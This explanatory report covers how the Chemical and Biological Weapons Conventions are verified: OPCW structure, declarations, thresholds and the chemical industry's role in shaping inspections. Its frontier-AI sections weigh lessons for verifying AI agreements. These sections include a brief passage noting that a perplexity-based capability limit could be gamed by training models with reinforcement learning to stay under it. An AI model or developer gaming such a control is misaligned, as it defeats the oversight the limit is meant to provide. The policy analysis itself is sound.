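# How industry, scientists and states verify the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and what AI monitoring could borrow

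## The two treaties and who does the checking

Most of the world's states have given up poison and disease as weapons under two treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and the CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of these weapons in war but let states make and keep them. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that states' reservations to the Protocol turned it largely into a promise not to use chemical weapons first.

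Verification, in arms control, means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps a treaty. The CWC has an organisation to do this, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit both military sites and private factories. The BWC has no equivalent body. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, judged that nobody had contemplated such deep monitoring of private business before the CWC, and that nobody had copied it since.

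The OPCW had 193 member states at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Eight had declared stocks of chemical weapons. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock, the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 70,500 tonnes of agent in the most dangerous category. That total covers only what the eight states declared. Most OPCW inspections are now in civilian industry (200 of 229 in 2024).

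### What the treaties ban

Under Article II of the CWC, whose text the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers more than a list of forbidden chemicals could. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on a riot, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the treaty. Munitions and equipment designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons in their own right, so an empty shell designed for this purpose is banned even if its filling is stored elsewhere.

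Chlorine is the standard hard case. Water companies disinfect with it and chemical plants make plastics from it, but the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives it as an example of a chemical that is on none of the treaty's lists and still raises security concerns. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to hurt or kill. Intentions are hard to inspect, so the treaty's words about type and quantity matter. A waterworks that holds only the chlorine it needs raises no question, but a depot owner with many tonnes of it, no water to treat and no customers would have to explain why.

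The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has yet made, which Trapp counts among its main functions. But it is too broad to show inspectors where to go, so the CWC lists chemicals in three schedules, ordered by the risk they pose and the extent of their civilian use. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with a history or clear potential as weapons and very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes on a large scale. Inspectors also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set quantity. The OPCW classes these plants as "other chemical production facilities".

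The three schedules determine only where inspectors look. A chemical on none of them is still a weapon if a government intends to poison people with it. Trapp points out that routine inspection therefore covers much less than the ban, while each state must ensure that all toxic chemicals under its jurisdiction, listed or not, are used only for permitted purposes. The world relies mainly on national governments to check the chemicals that the ban covers but routine inspection does not.

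The BWC follows the same logic. It prohibits the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no justification for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. Brewers and vaccine makers both use fermenters, closed tanks in which microbes multiply in a warm, stirred broth. Whether a fermenter's owner is breaking the treaty depends on what is growing in it, how much there is and what it is for, and a clean, empty tank shows none of these things. The two treaties overlap on toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Ricin, which comes from the castor bean, falls under both, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, and is listed in the CWC's Schedule 1.

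### The parts of the OPCW

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes three organs of the OPCW. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has one vote. It normally meets once a year, approves the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours of further talks, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

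The Executive Council oversees the treaty between those meetings. The Conference elects its 41 member states for two years by a regional formula, and 16 of the seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industry in their region. Governments whose companies have the most to lose from badly run inspections are therefore assured a say in supervising them. Decisions of substance need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

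The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, made up of the Director-General, the inspectors, and the scientific and administrative personnel. It carries out the inspections and has no vote. Its members may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments commit not to try to influence them. The Director-General may serve at most two four-year terms.

Every member state must also have a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. The U.S. Code's *Designation of United States National Authority* gives this role to the State Department. These offices exist because the treaty binds states, while chemical companies must follow the law of the country they work in. The OPCW likewise says national laws are so important because its checks extend to private companies as well as government sites. Some of these laws also apply abroad, such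 as India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies as well as everyone in India.

A company records what it makes, uses and trades, and reports the relevant part to its government. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft implementing laws, recommends in its guidance *National Implementation Measures* that every member adopt control measures, including the ability to collect these figures for yearly reports to the OPCW. The National Authority assembles the company figures into a declaration, the state's formal report of its relevant facilities, activities and transfers, and sends it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat's staff examine the declarations, inspect a selection of the sites and raise anything odd with the state concerned, which should settle most questions. If a doubt about compliance remains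 after these consultations, Article VIII requires the Secretariat to report it to the Executive Council.

### Facts and verdicts

The Secretariat is mainly responsible for collecting evidence. Its inspectors examine buildings and equipment, read records, interview people, take photographs and collect samples, and escorts from the inspected state may watch. States can also question one another directly or through the Council.

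It is harder to settle who should interpret the evidence. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators of the CWC and later spent thirteen years in senior posts at the Secretariat, says the staff must translate the legal and political question of whether a state has broken the treaty into technical questions that measurements can settle. For this to work, the technical finding has to bear directly on the legal question, the method has to give results that others can reproduce within a known margin of error, and there must be agreed criteria for drawing a conclusion from the result. A laboratory can establish that a sample contains a certain compound, but whether its presence was legitimate depends on quantity and purpose, and the state will have its own account of both. The staff therefore only report findings that bear on the suspicion, and the member states decide whether the treaty has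 been broken.

Trapp finds the Chemical Weapons Convention vague about who decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators insisted that each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, since it can decide by majority, whereas the Conference must first seek consensus. The treaty also explicitly requires the Council to consider whether a breach has occurred after a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection that one state demands because it suspects another). His inference is reasonable, but it leaves governments free to reach their own conclusions too, and they do.

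In practice, the member states have often avoided judging whether a country has complied. For about its first fifteen years, the Council worked by consensus and put off what it could not agree on. Officials treated many lapses, such as missing declarations, as shortcomings in implementation and offered help, because the word "non-compliance" would have caused political offence. In the clearest case, it was plain by 2011 that Russia and the United States, which had the largest arsenals, would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Nobody disputed this, but the Conference did not declare a breach. It required both countries to finish as early as possible, under continued inspection and with regular reports, and its decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble. Trapp regards this as good management because it kept both countries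 cooperating.

When the member states do want to act, the Council first asks the state concerned to fix the problem within a set time. If the state does not, *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference to restrict or suspend its rights. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to members. Grave cases go to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The OPCW cannot authorise force, and Article VIII bars it from expelling a member. In 2021 Syria became the first member to lose its rights, and it regained them in July 2026 (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

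### What each actor supplies

States, companies and their trade associations, scientific bodies, and international staff all do this work. Only a government can compel a company to report, let foreign inspectors into a factory or prosecute an offender. Only a member state can demand a challenge inspection, which the Council can stop only with a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members).

Companies know things that governments would not otherwise learn, such as what a plant made last year, how much raw material its process wastes and who bought the product. Industry associations can tell negotiators which rules a working factory could operate under, then explain the agreed rules to hundreds of firms at once.

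Scientific bodies supply findings that people on opposite sides of a dispute can accept. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who serve in a personal capacity and advise the Director-General on developments in science and technology. Laboratories must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests before they analyse its samples. A government knows what its own companies report, but the OPCW's international Secretariat receives reports from all members and can compare one state's figures with another's. It also applies the same procedures everywhere, whereas a rival state's inspectors would struggle to convince anyone that they did.

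The National Authority is an obvious weak point in this arrangement. It collects the companies' figures and escorts the inspectors, and it is part of the government being checked. This does little harm when the danger is a careless or dishonest company, but when the government itself is cheating, most of the information passes through an office that the government controls.

The BWC has no international inspectors. Member states have agreed to exchange yearly national reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody has a mandate to check them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of international security agreements, describes a system of voluntary information-sharing with no formal inspection process. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council. If someone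 appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send investigators from a roster of experts nominated by states, but this mechanism doesn't cover hidden production. States were still discussing compliance and verification in a working group in 2024. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group's December session could not even agree to recommend two less ambitious bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to promote cooperation, because a single state objected to the chair's proposal.

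### Frontier AI

Wasil and colleagues studied these treaties to draw lessons for artificial intelligence (AI), which, like chemistry and biology, can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them. A developer trains such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that supply the power and cooling they need. An outsider could in principle count chips and data centres because they are physical objects, but a finished model is a computer file that anyone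 who holds it can copy.

Over 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a 2023 summit in Britain that advanced AI poses risks best addressed through international cooperation. A year later, Wasil and colleagues concluded that any international agreement on AI would probably need effective verification as its foundation. As of December 2026, no frontier AI treaty with verification exists.

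## How the chemical industry helped write the rules it is checked by

American chemical companies that had made poison gas on a large scale during the First World War lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, a ban on using such weapons, and helped to defeat it in the US Senate in the 1920s. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. By 1991 the industry's main association was asking diplomats to send inspectors to more chemical plants, including those of its own members. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, described this reversal in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*.

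### From wariness to support

According to OTA, the turning point came during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. Veterans who blamed Agent Orange for their illnesses sued seven of its makers, and Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to protect. The association also wanted to help shape a treaty rather than have to accept one it disliked, and it saw that opposing a ban on poison gas would look terrible.

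Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, arranged for negotiators to visit chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and others during the 1980s. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes Pugwash as an informal setting where negotiators could discuss questions that were not yet ready for formal talks.

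For nearly a decade, supporting a treaty demanded little of the CMA's members, because a treaty was a distant prospect. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections to check that chemical plants were not making weapons. The Soviet position changed in 1986 and 1987, and in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. In October the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. The association also set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met US officials regularly to discuss the unsettled points. Its chairman, Will Carpenter of Monsanto, later testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

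Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that industry took an interest late, because a treaty had suddenly come within reach. OTA's date of 1978 fits this if the association adopted a position early but had its executives work on it only when the treaty looked likely. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, likewise sees political change in the Soviet Union as decisive. Companies therefore probably influenced what the treaty contains more than whether it exists.

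Their support in 1987 had conditions. According to Bernauer, the CMA urged Washington to press for protection of trade secrets, opposed wider checks on whether factories were making weapons, and said that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. Most of them also advised on inspection procedures, data reporting and the design of the future Secretariat, and from 1987 their representatives met negotiators in Geneva.

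### The Canberra conference

In March 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies. It was originally about trade, particularly how to keep the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons from countries that wanted to make them. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and Western firms had supplied a plant at Rabta in Libya that the United States believed was meant to produce them.

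Many developing countries objected that export controls were discriminatory, since the controls could keep technology from them while other countries kept their chemical weapons. In June, faced with a possible boycott, Australia redefined the meeting as an effort to support the treaty talks. In August the Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned states in the Geneva negotiations, still warned the organisers not to use the meeting to promote export controls.

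The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the industry representatives spoke for about 95 percent of the world's chemical production. Libya and Syria stayed away. Producers jointly pledged to work with governments toward a global ban and to help speed up the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the major producers had previously disagreed about the proposed inspections, and the pledge followed months of private negotiation among American, European, Japanese and Australian companies. The last obstacle was persuading developing countries, which feared that a ban would hold back their economies, so the industry's declaration asked for a treaty that protects free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals.

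The pledge was not binding, but it led to a standing industry forum in Geneva, where associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Britain and Western Europe regularly advised the negotiators on draft provisions. Several national associations also announced schemes for their members to watch for suspicious orders.

### Trial inspections

The people drafting the inspection rules had hardly any experience to draw on, because earlier arms treaties had seldom covered civilian factories. Governments therefore held national trial inspections, in which a government and a company tested the draft treaty's procedures at a real site. The government then reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where about 40 states were negotiating the treaty. Australia submitted a report on a trial at a chemical plant as early as June 1986.

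The trials exposed problems that were hard to foresee in negotiations. In one trial, which negotiators discussed in 1989, inspectors had to confirm what a firm had declared about a single Schedule 2 chemical and check that the firm was making no Schedule 1 chemicals. The production unit was inside a large integrated works, and the Schedule 2 chemical was a common commercial product that the inspectors could not tell apart from others made there.

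Canada held its second trial at a Merck Frosst drug plant in Pointe Claire, Quebec, and reported on it in August 1990. *Inspections on Request*, from the journal that published Cooper (1990), describes this trial as focusing less on how a factory makes a listed chemical than on how it consumes one or blends it into a product. The Canadians also studied how the inspection affected the company's confidential information. Drawing on the 1990 report on the second American trial, OTA suggested that inspectors might take random samples from undeclared vessels connected to declared reactors, since a cheat could divert material into them.

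Governments also rehearsed challenge inspections, mostly at military sites. France held one at an ammunition depot in June 1990, the Soviet Union reported on another, and Britain held six. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, writes that in the early ones the hosts gave access only little by little. The inspectors grew more suspicious. They also grew frustrated, especially when they struggled to get into a building and then found it empty.

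Britain dealt with this in its exercises by letting the inspectors choose which areas to enter. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let them pick any 20 percent of the bunkers, then covered the sensitive parts of the weapons inside before opening the doors. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors pick up to 20 percent of them. Cooper argues that a host who cannot predict the choice cannot safely hide chemical weapons anywhere. That claim is too strong for a small stock. If only one of forty zones hides something, a team that enters eight of them has a one-in-five chance of finding it. If five zones do, the chance is about 69 percent. Still, the exercises gave negotiators a tested way to combine access with secrecy, which the treaty later provided for in its rules on managed access.

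### What industry changed in the text

OTA credits the industry forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect trade secrets, and says the forum's experts helped shape the procedures for commercial plants. Carpenter said industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the International Council of Chemical Associations, the global federation of trade associations, also claims a part in the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which governs how the OPCW handles secret information. The annex would have needed industry's advice in any case, since only companies knew which facts a competitor could exploit.

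In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed that every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be open to random inspection. The draft treaty had concentrated on plants that made chemicals with both civilian and military uses, which were mainly in Western countries. Under the proposal, any single plant would face a low chance of a visit, the burden would fall more evenly across countries, and a government could no longer assume that an ordinary chemical plant was a safe place to make weapons. In return, industry wanted procedures that protected its legitimate business interests.

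This was a large change from 1987, when the CMA opposed wider checks. The proposal served the companies, because it would subject foreign competitors to the same inspections. It also closed a gap, because monitoring only known weapons ingredients would have missed factories that could switch to making them.

Negotiators widened the regime considerably, but less than industry had asked. The United States supported industry's proposal at first, then realised that it would open some highly sensitive military sites to routine inspection, and pushed for a narrower definition. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower one, to spare their young chemical industries. This argument is a large part of why plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are routinely inspected. OTA estimated that, in the United States alone, 200 to 300 plants handled enough Schedule 2 chemicals to fall under the treaty,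 about 1,000 made enough Schedule 3 chemicals, and at least 10,000 made enough unlisted ones.

### Why companies agreed

Concern for reputation fits the evidence well. OTA expected that American producers would not openly oppose ratification, because the public strongly supported a ban. Occidental Chemical acted on this concern in 1990, when it refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for its new nerve gas shells, although the government tried to make it sell. But reputation explains only why companies endorsed the treaty, which they could have done with a press release. The wish to avoid an unworkable text better explains why the CMA gave executives' time to the drafting and its members opened their plants.

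Trade penalties explain less of the industry's position on the treaty than their prominence suggests. Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside it, and after five years they could consider a similar ban on Schedule 3 chemicals. OTA pointed out that an American-owned subsidiary in a country that stayed out might lose its supplies and have to close. The United States had net chemical exports of about $16 billion in 1992, so its producers had reason to care about market access, but Schedule 2 chemicals were only a small part of the industry. The penalties also can't explain the CMA's position in 1978, long before states agreed on the text.

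The treaty's trade restrictions on non-members mattered more once it was certain to take effect, because the United States would face them if it stayed out. By 1996 the CMA was publicly arguing with Senator Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, over its costs. Hungary's ratification, the sixty-fifth, started a 180-day countdown before the treaty took effect, and Moss describes other states rushing to join before the first Conference. The Senate gave its consent in April 1997, days before the treaty entered into force on 29 April. OTA also thought that Washington might eventually relax its strict export controls on some countries that joined, which would help American exporters.

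Companies also hoped for a single rule that applied to everyone. The International Council of Chemical Associations argues that controls must be universal to avoid distorting competition. But within the United States, the treaty added to existing rules without replacing any. Chemical firms already reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace safety regulator, the Census Bureau and hundreds of state and local bodies. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, some 1,700 people spent most of their time on data for regulators. OTA found that the government could not reuse these reports, because the treaty covered other chemicals, set some lower thresholds, applied to users as well as makers, and imposed shorter deadlines.

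Large firms could absorb the extra costs, which Carpenter called "incremental", and the biggest companies expected no significant increase in staff. OTA expected a proportionately heavier burden on small manufacturers that made chemicals to order, because they often could not predict the coming year's production and would have to correct their forecasts repeatedly. The big producers' consent was therefore weak evidence that the rest of the industry could bear the burden.

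States also applied the international rule less uniformly than companies had hoped. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, the International Council complained that more than half of the members had yet to adopt the necessary national laws. States also set different concentration limits, from 0 to 80 percent, above which a mixture containing a listed chemical had to be reported, so a company could have to report a product in one country but not in another.

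The industry's greatest fear was that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets. OTA judged that inspections might add only marginally to the existing risk of industrial espionage, and that companies could manage that risk by preparing well and covering sensitive equipment. The International Council's experience supports this judgment, since by 2008 it knew of no major problem with the Secretariat's handling of confidential information. Drug companies had nevertheless opposed inspections under the BWC, partly out of the same fear.

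### What the associations do now

The International Council of Chemical Associations represents about 80 percent of world chemical production through its members. It speaks for industry at the OPCW and promotes Responsible Care, a voluntary code on safety, health and the environment that associations in 45 countries have adopted. Trapp notes that the industry has included CWC compliance in this code. Companies have also opened plants and training facilities to the OPCW's trainee inspectors, and they support its training scheme, the Associate Programme.

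National Authorities and industry representatives began meeting annually in Doha in 2014, with funding from Qatar. The OPCW's *Collaboration Between National Authorities and Chemical Industry* (2019) counts 178 international participants from 49 member states at the first five meetings. Each state must nominate one official and one person from industry, though the Secretariat applies this rule flexibly. The International Council sends experts, and participants discuss how to improve inspections, inform companies and protect chemicals from terrorists. In 2018 they proposed help desks for companies, national registers of relevant small firms, and rewards from national associations for good practice. Some also complained that inspectors kept returning to declared sites that posed little risk, while other sites went undeclared.

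In the OPCW's own review, participants said they understood the treaty better after attending, but the Secretariat could not show whether the discussions changed anything at home. It often did not know whether company representatives held any position in their national association. Associations also tend to be weaker where the industry is young, which limits what they can do in the countries that most need help.

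Associations do not inspect plants under the treaty or decide whether a state or a company has broken it, and they struggle to reach firms that are not members. The CMA kept its 180 members well informed, but the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, and OTA found that many small firms did not know the treaty would cover them. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars, and only 110 took part. Some of the rest were apparently waiting for the domestic law. OTA suggested working through specialised associations, such as those for paints, adhesives or plastics, but the government still had to find the remaining companies.

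### The worry about capture

When an industry helps write its own inspection rules, people may suspect capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The companies had leverage. OTA warned that if they found the checks too burdensome, they could set off a political backlash that would make the treaty harder to carry out.

The strongest evidence for the suspicion is the International Council's 2008 paper. In it, the Council said that industry had always understood routine inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. It wanted challenge inspections to handle suspected violations, and it opposed more intensive routine inspections. In 1993, by contrast, OTA had described routine inspections as a way to detect, and so deter, the use of declared plants for weapons. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2008, so if routine inspections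 were not meant to catch violations either, the treaty had no working means of detecting cheating in industry. The Council also gave low priority to resolving the problems with chemical sampling, though samples are among the hardest evidence to fake.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that governments made the decisions. When industry asked for wider coverage in 1991, governments narrowed it. OTA also observed that American negotiators often spoke of trade secrets when military secrets were harder to protect. Bernauer thought consultation could also help by removing sources of opposition before national parliaments voted on the treaty.

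Chemical companies supported rules that covered more plants, including their competitors', but resisted more thorough inspections of each one. Their advice is therefore more trustworthy on how a factory works than on how thoroughly inspectors should examine it.

### AI companies and their own rules

Frontier AI has a younger and smaller industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes reports on how developers can test models and manage their risks, and helps fund safety research. In 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This work resembles Responsible Care and the information schemes of the chemical associations. The Forum has no power to inspect its members, and those six companies did not include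 xAI, the developer of Grok, or any Chinese developer. At Canberra, by contrast, industry representatives spoke for almost all of the world's chemical production.

Anthropic's draft law was closer to ordinary lobbying. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Politico had published a confidential bill the company was circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators of AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

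The chemical associations lobbied too, and OTA expected them to fight for their interests in the American implementing law. Anthropic's draft, like the CMA's 1987 statement, accepted oversight in principle but limited how far it could go. However, the chemical associations also put their proposals to some 40 governments with conflicting interests, whose experts could test them. Outside experts cannot test one company's confidential draft in this way until somebody leaks it.

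An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a trial. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A tester calculates it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, reversing the sign and raising *e* to the result. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

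Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build more powerful models while staying under the limit.

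OpenAI's proposal resembles the Canberra pledge in that company leaders endorsed a restriction before anyone had worked out the procedures. Kaplan's reply did part of what a trial inspection did by applying a draft rule to real models and reporting where the rule would fail. But Anthropic measured its own models, and it had a commercial interest in the result because it competes with OpenAI. Canada's trial was more informative because a government took part and reported the results to other governments, some of which distrusted each other. An equivalent for AI would be a company that lets an outside team test a draft rule during a real training run and publish which violations it would have missed and which company secrets it learned.

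## What states and companies must declare

Each member of the CWC must tell the OPCW every year which of its plants handle chemicals that the treaty covers. Inspectors later compare what they find at a site with the state's declaration.

### From a company's records to The Hague

Consider a hypothetical factory in England that makes additives for plastics. In 2025 it used 12 tonnes of a chemical from part B of Schedule 2, which lists ingredients for weapons, and made 600 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the firm must give the British government the information it requests and let OPCW inspectors onto the site. Universities and individuals must do the same. Britain's National Authority collects figures from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the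 Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

Early in 2026 the firm's staff add up the year's purchases, stocks and production, and enter the totals in the National Authority's secure online database. Officials combine them with everyone else's figures and send the national declaration to The Hague through the Secure Information Exchange, the OPCW's online system for classified documents (OPCW, 2026). Companies have little time to do this. Britain, for example, sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, less than eleven weeks after the year ended.

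For a Schedule 2 chemical, the state must declare the site's name, owner and address, the building where the plant stands, the plant's capacity, and whether the plant is used only for that chemical. It must also declare how many tonnes the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose. If the site sells the chemical, the state reports the kind of buyer and any countries the site exports to, but not the customers' names. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* reproduces the treaty text that sets these requirements.

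The OPCW learns much less about the 600 tonnes of unlisted chemicals. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a factory must declare its name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of plants, and whether it produces under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. This factory falls in the lowest range, and the OPCW never learns which chemicals it made.

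In the autumn the firm also files a forecast of its Schedule 2 work for 2027. If it later plans extra work with the chemical, Britain must declare that work at least five days before it begins.

Other member states can ask the Secretariat for part of this information. For a Schedule 2 site, they can learn its owner, its location, which listed chemicals it handles and broadly what it does with them. The treaty excludes capacity, tonnages and purposes from what the Secretariat shares, and a competitor would want those details most. A state can also ask for more secrecy. The OPCW names seven of the eight states that declared chemical weapons but calls the eighth "a State Party" because that government asked it to treat the name as highly protected.

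### Thresholds and numbers

A site must be declared when its yearly quantities pass a declaration threshold. Inspectors can make routine visits only if the quantities also pass an inspection threshold, which is often higher.

| Category | Declaration threshold, per year | Inspection threshold, per year | Declarable facilities, end of 2024 | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research, medicine or drugs; any amount for protective work | Same | 28 | 28 |
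| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
| OCPFs | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in either case | 4,617 | 4,441 |

Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority (NACWC). The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 chemicals (UK National Authority, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals*, 2025). It is smaller for Schedule 3 chemicals, for which British sites must declare production above 30 tonnes (UK National Authority, *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*, 2025). Plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals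 must be declared and are open to inspection at that same threshold.

The imagined factory is therefore open to inspection on both grounds. Cutting its use of the Schedule 2 chemical to 8 tonnes for one year would not exempt it, because the threshold applies to any of the previous three years and to the forecast for the next. For unlisted chemicals only the previous year counts, so a plant that makes chemicals to order can enter and leave the list as its contracts change.

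The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a member state may make no more than one tonne of them a year, and facilities other than its single small-scale plant may make at most 10 kg each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes need not declare anything, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Britain still requires most people who handle Schedule 1 chemicals to have a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and two of them could make the chemicals as well as use them.

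The OPCW counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 states at the end of 2024, and 84 percent were "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). The category is large because it covers sites that make nearly any carbon compound, except those that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

States also report national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, these totals include imports and exports by country. Britain sets no minimum quantity for companies reporting towards the totals, so 253 organisations did so in 2025, compared with 66 that declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals.

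### Late, missing and mistaken declarations

States have three declaration deadlines each year. They must forecast the coming year's Schedule 1 activity by 2 October, at least 90 days before the year begins. Forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 are due by 1 November, 60 days before the year begins. Reports on the past year are due by the end of March, within 90 days of the year's end.

In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that reported on the previous year did so on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that eight of the 76 had nothing to declare. Of the 88 states with something to declare, 68 were on time, or 77 percent. Even this figure overstates timeliness, because the Secretariat counts a whole declaration as on time if one part arrives before the deadline. Ten of the 20 late states took more than 30 days.

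States submit their declarations more punctually than they used to, but they have stopped improving. The number of late states peaked at 48 for activities in 2003 and fell to 8 for 2018 before rising again. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six with nothing to declare, compared with 76 a year earlier. Kuwait sent its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Wealthy states with large chemical industries also miss deadlines, such as Belgium, which missed both forecast deadlines for 2026. The OPCW says delays can hold up the evaluation of declarations and the planning of inspections.

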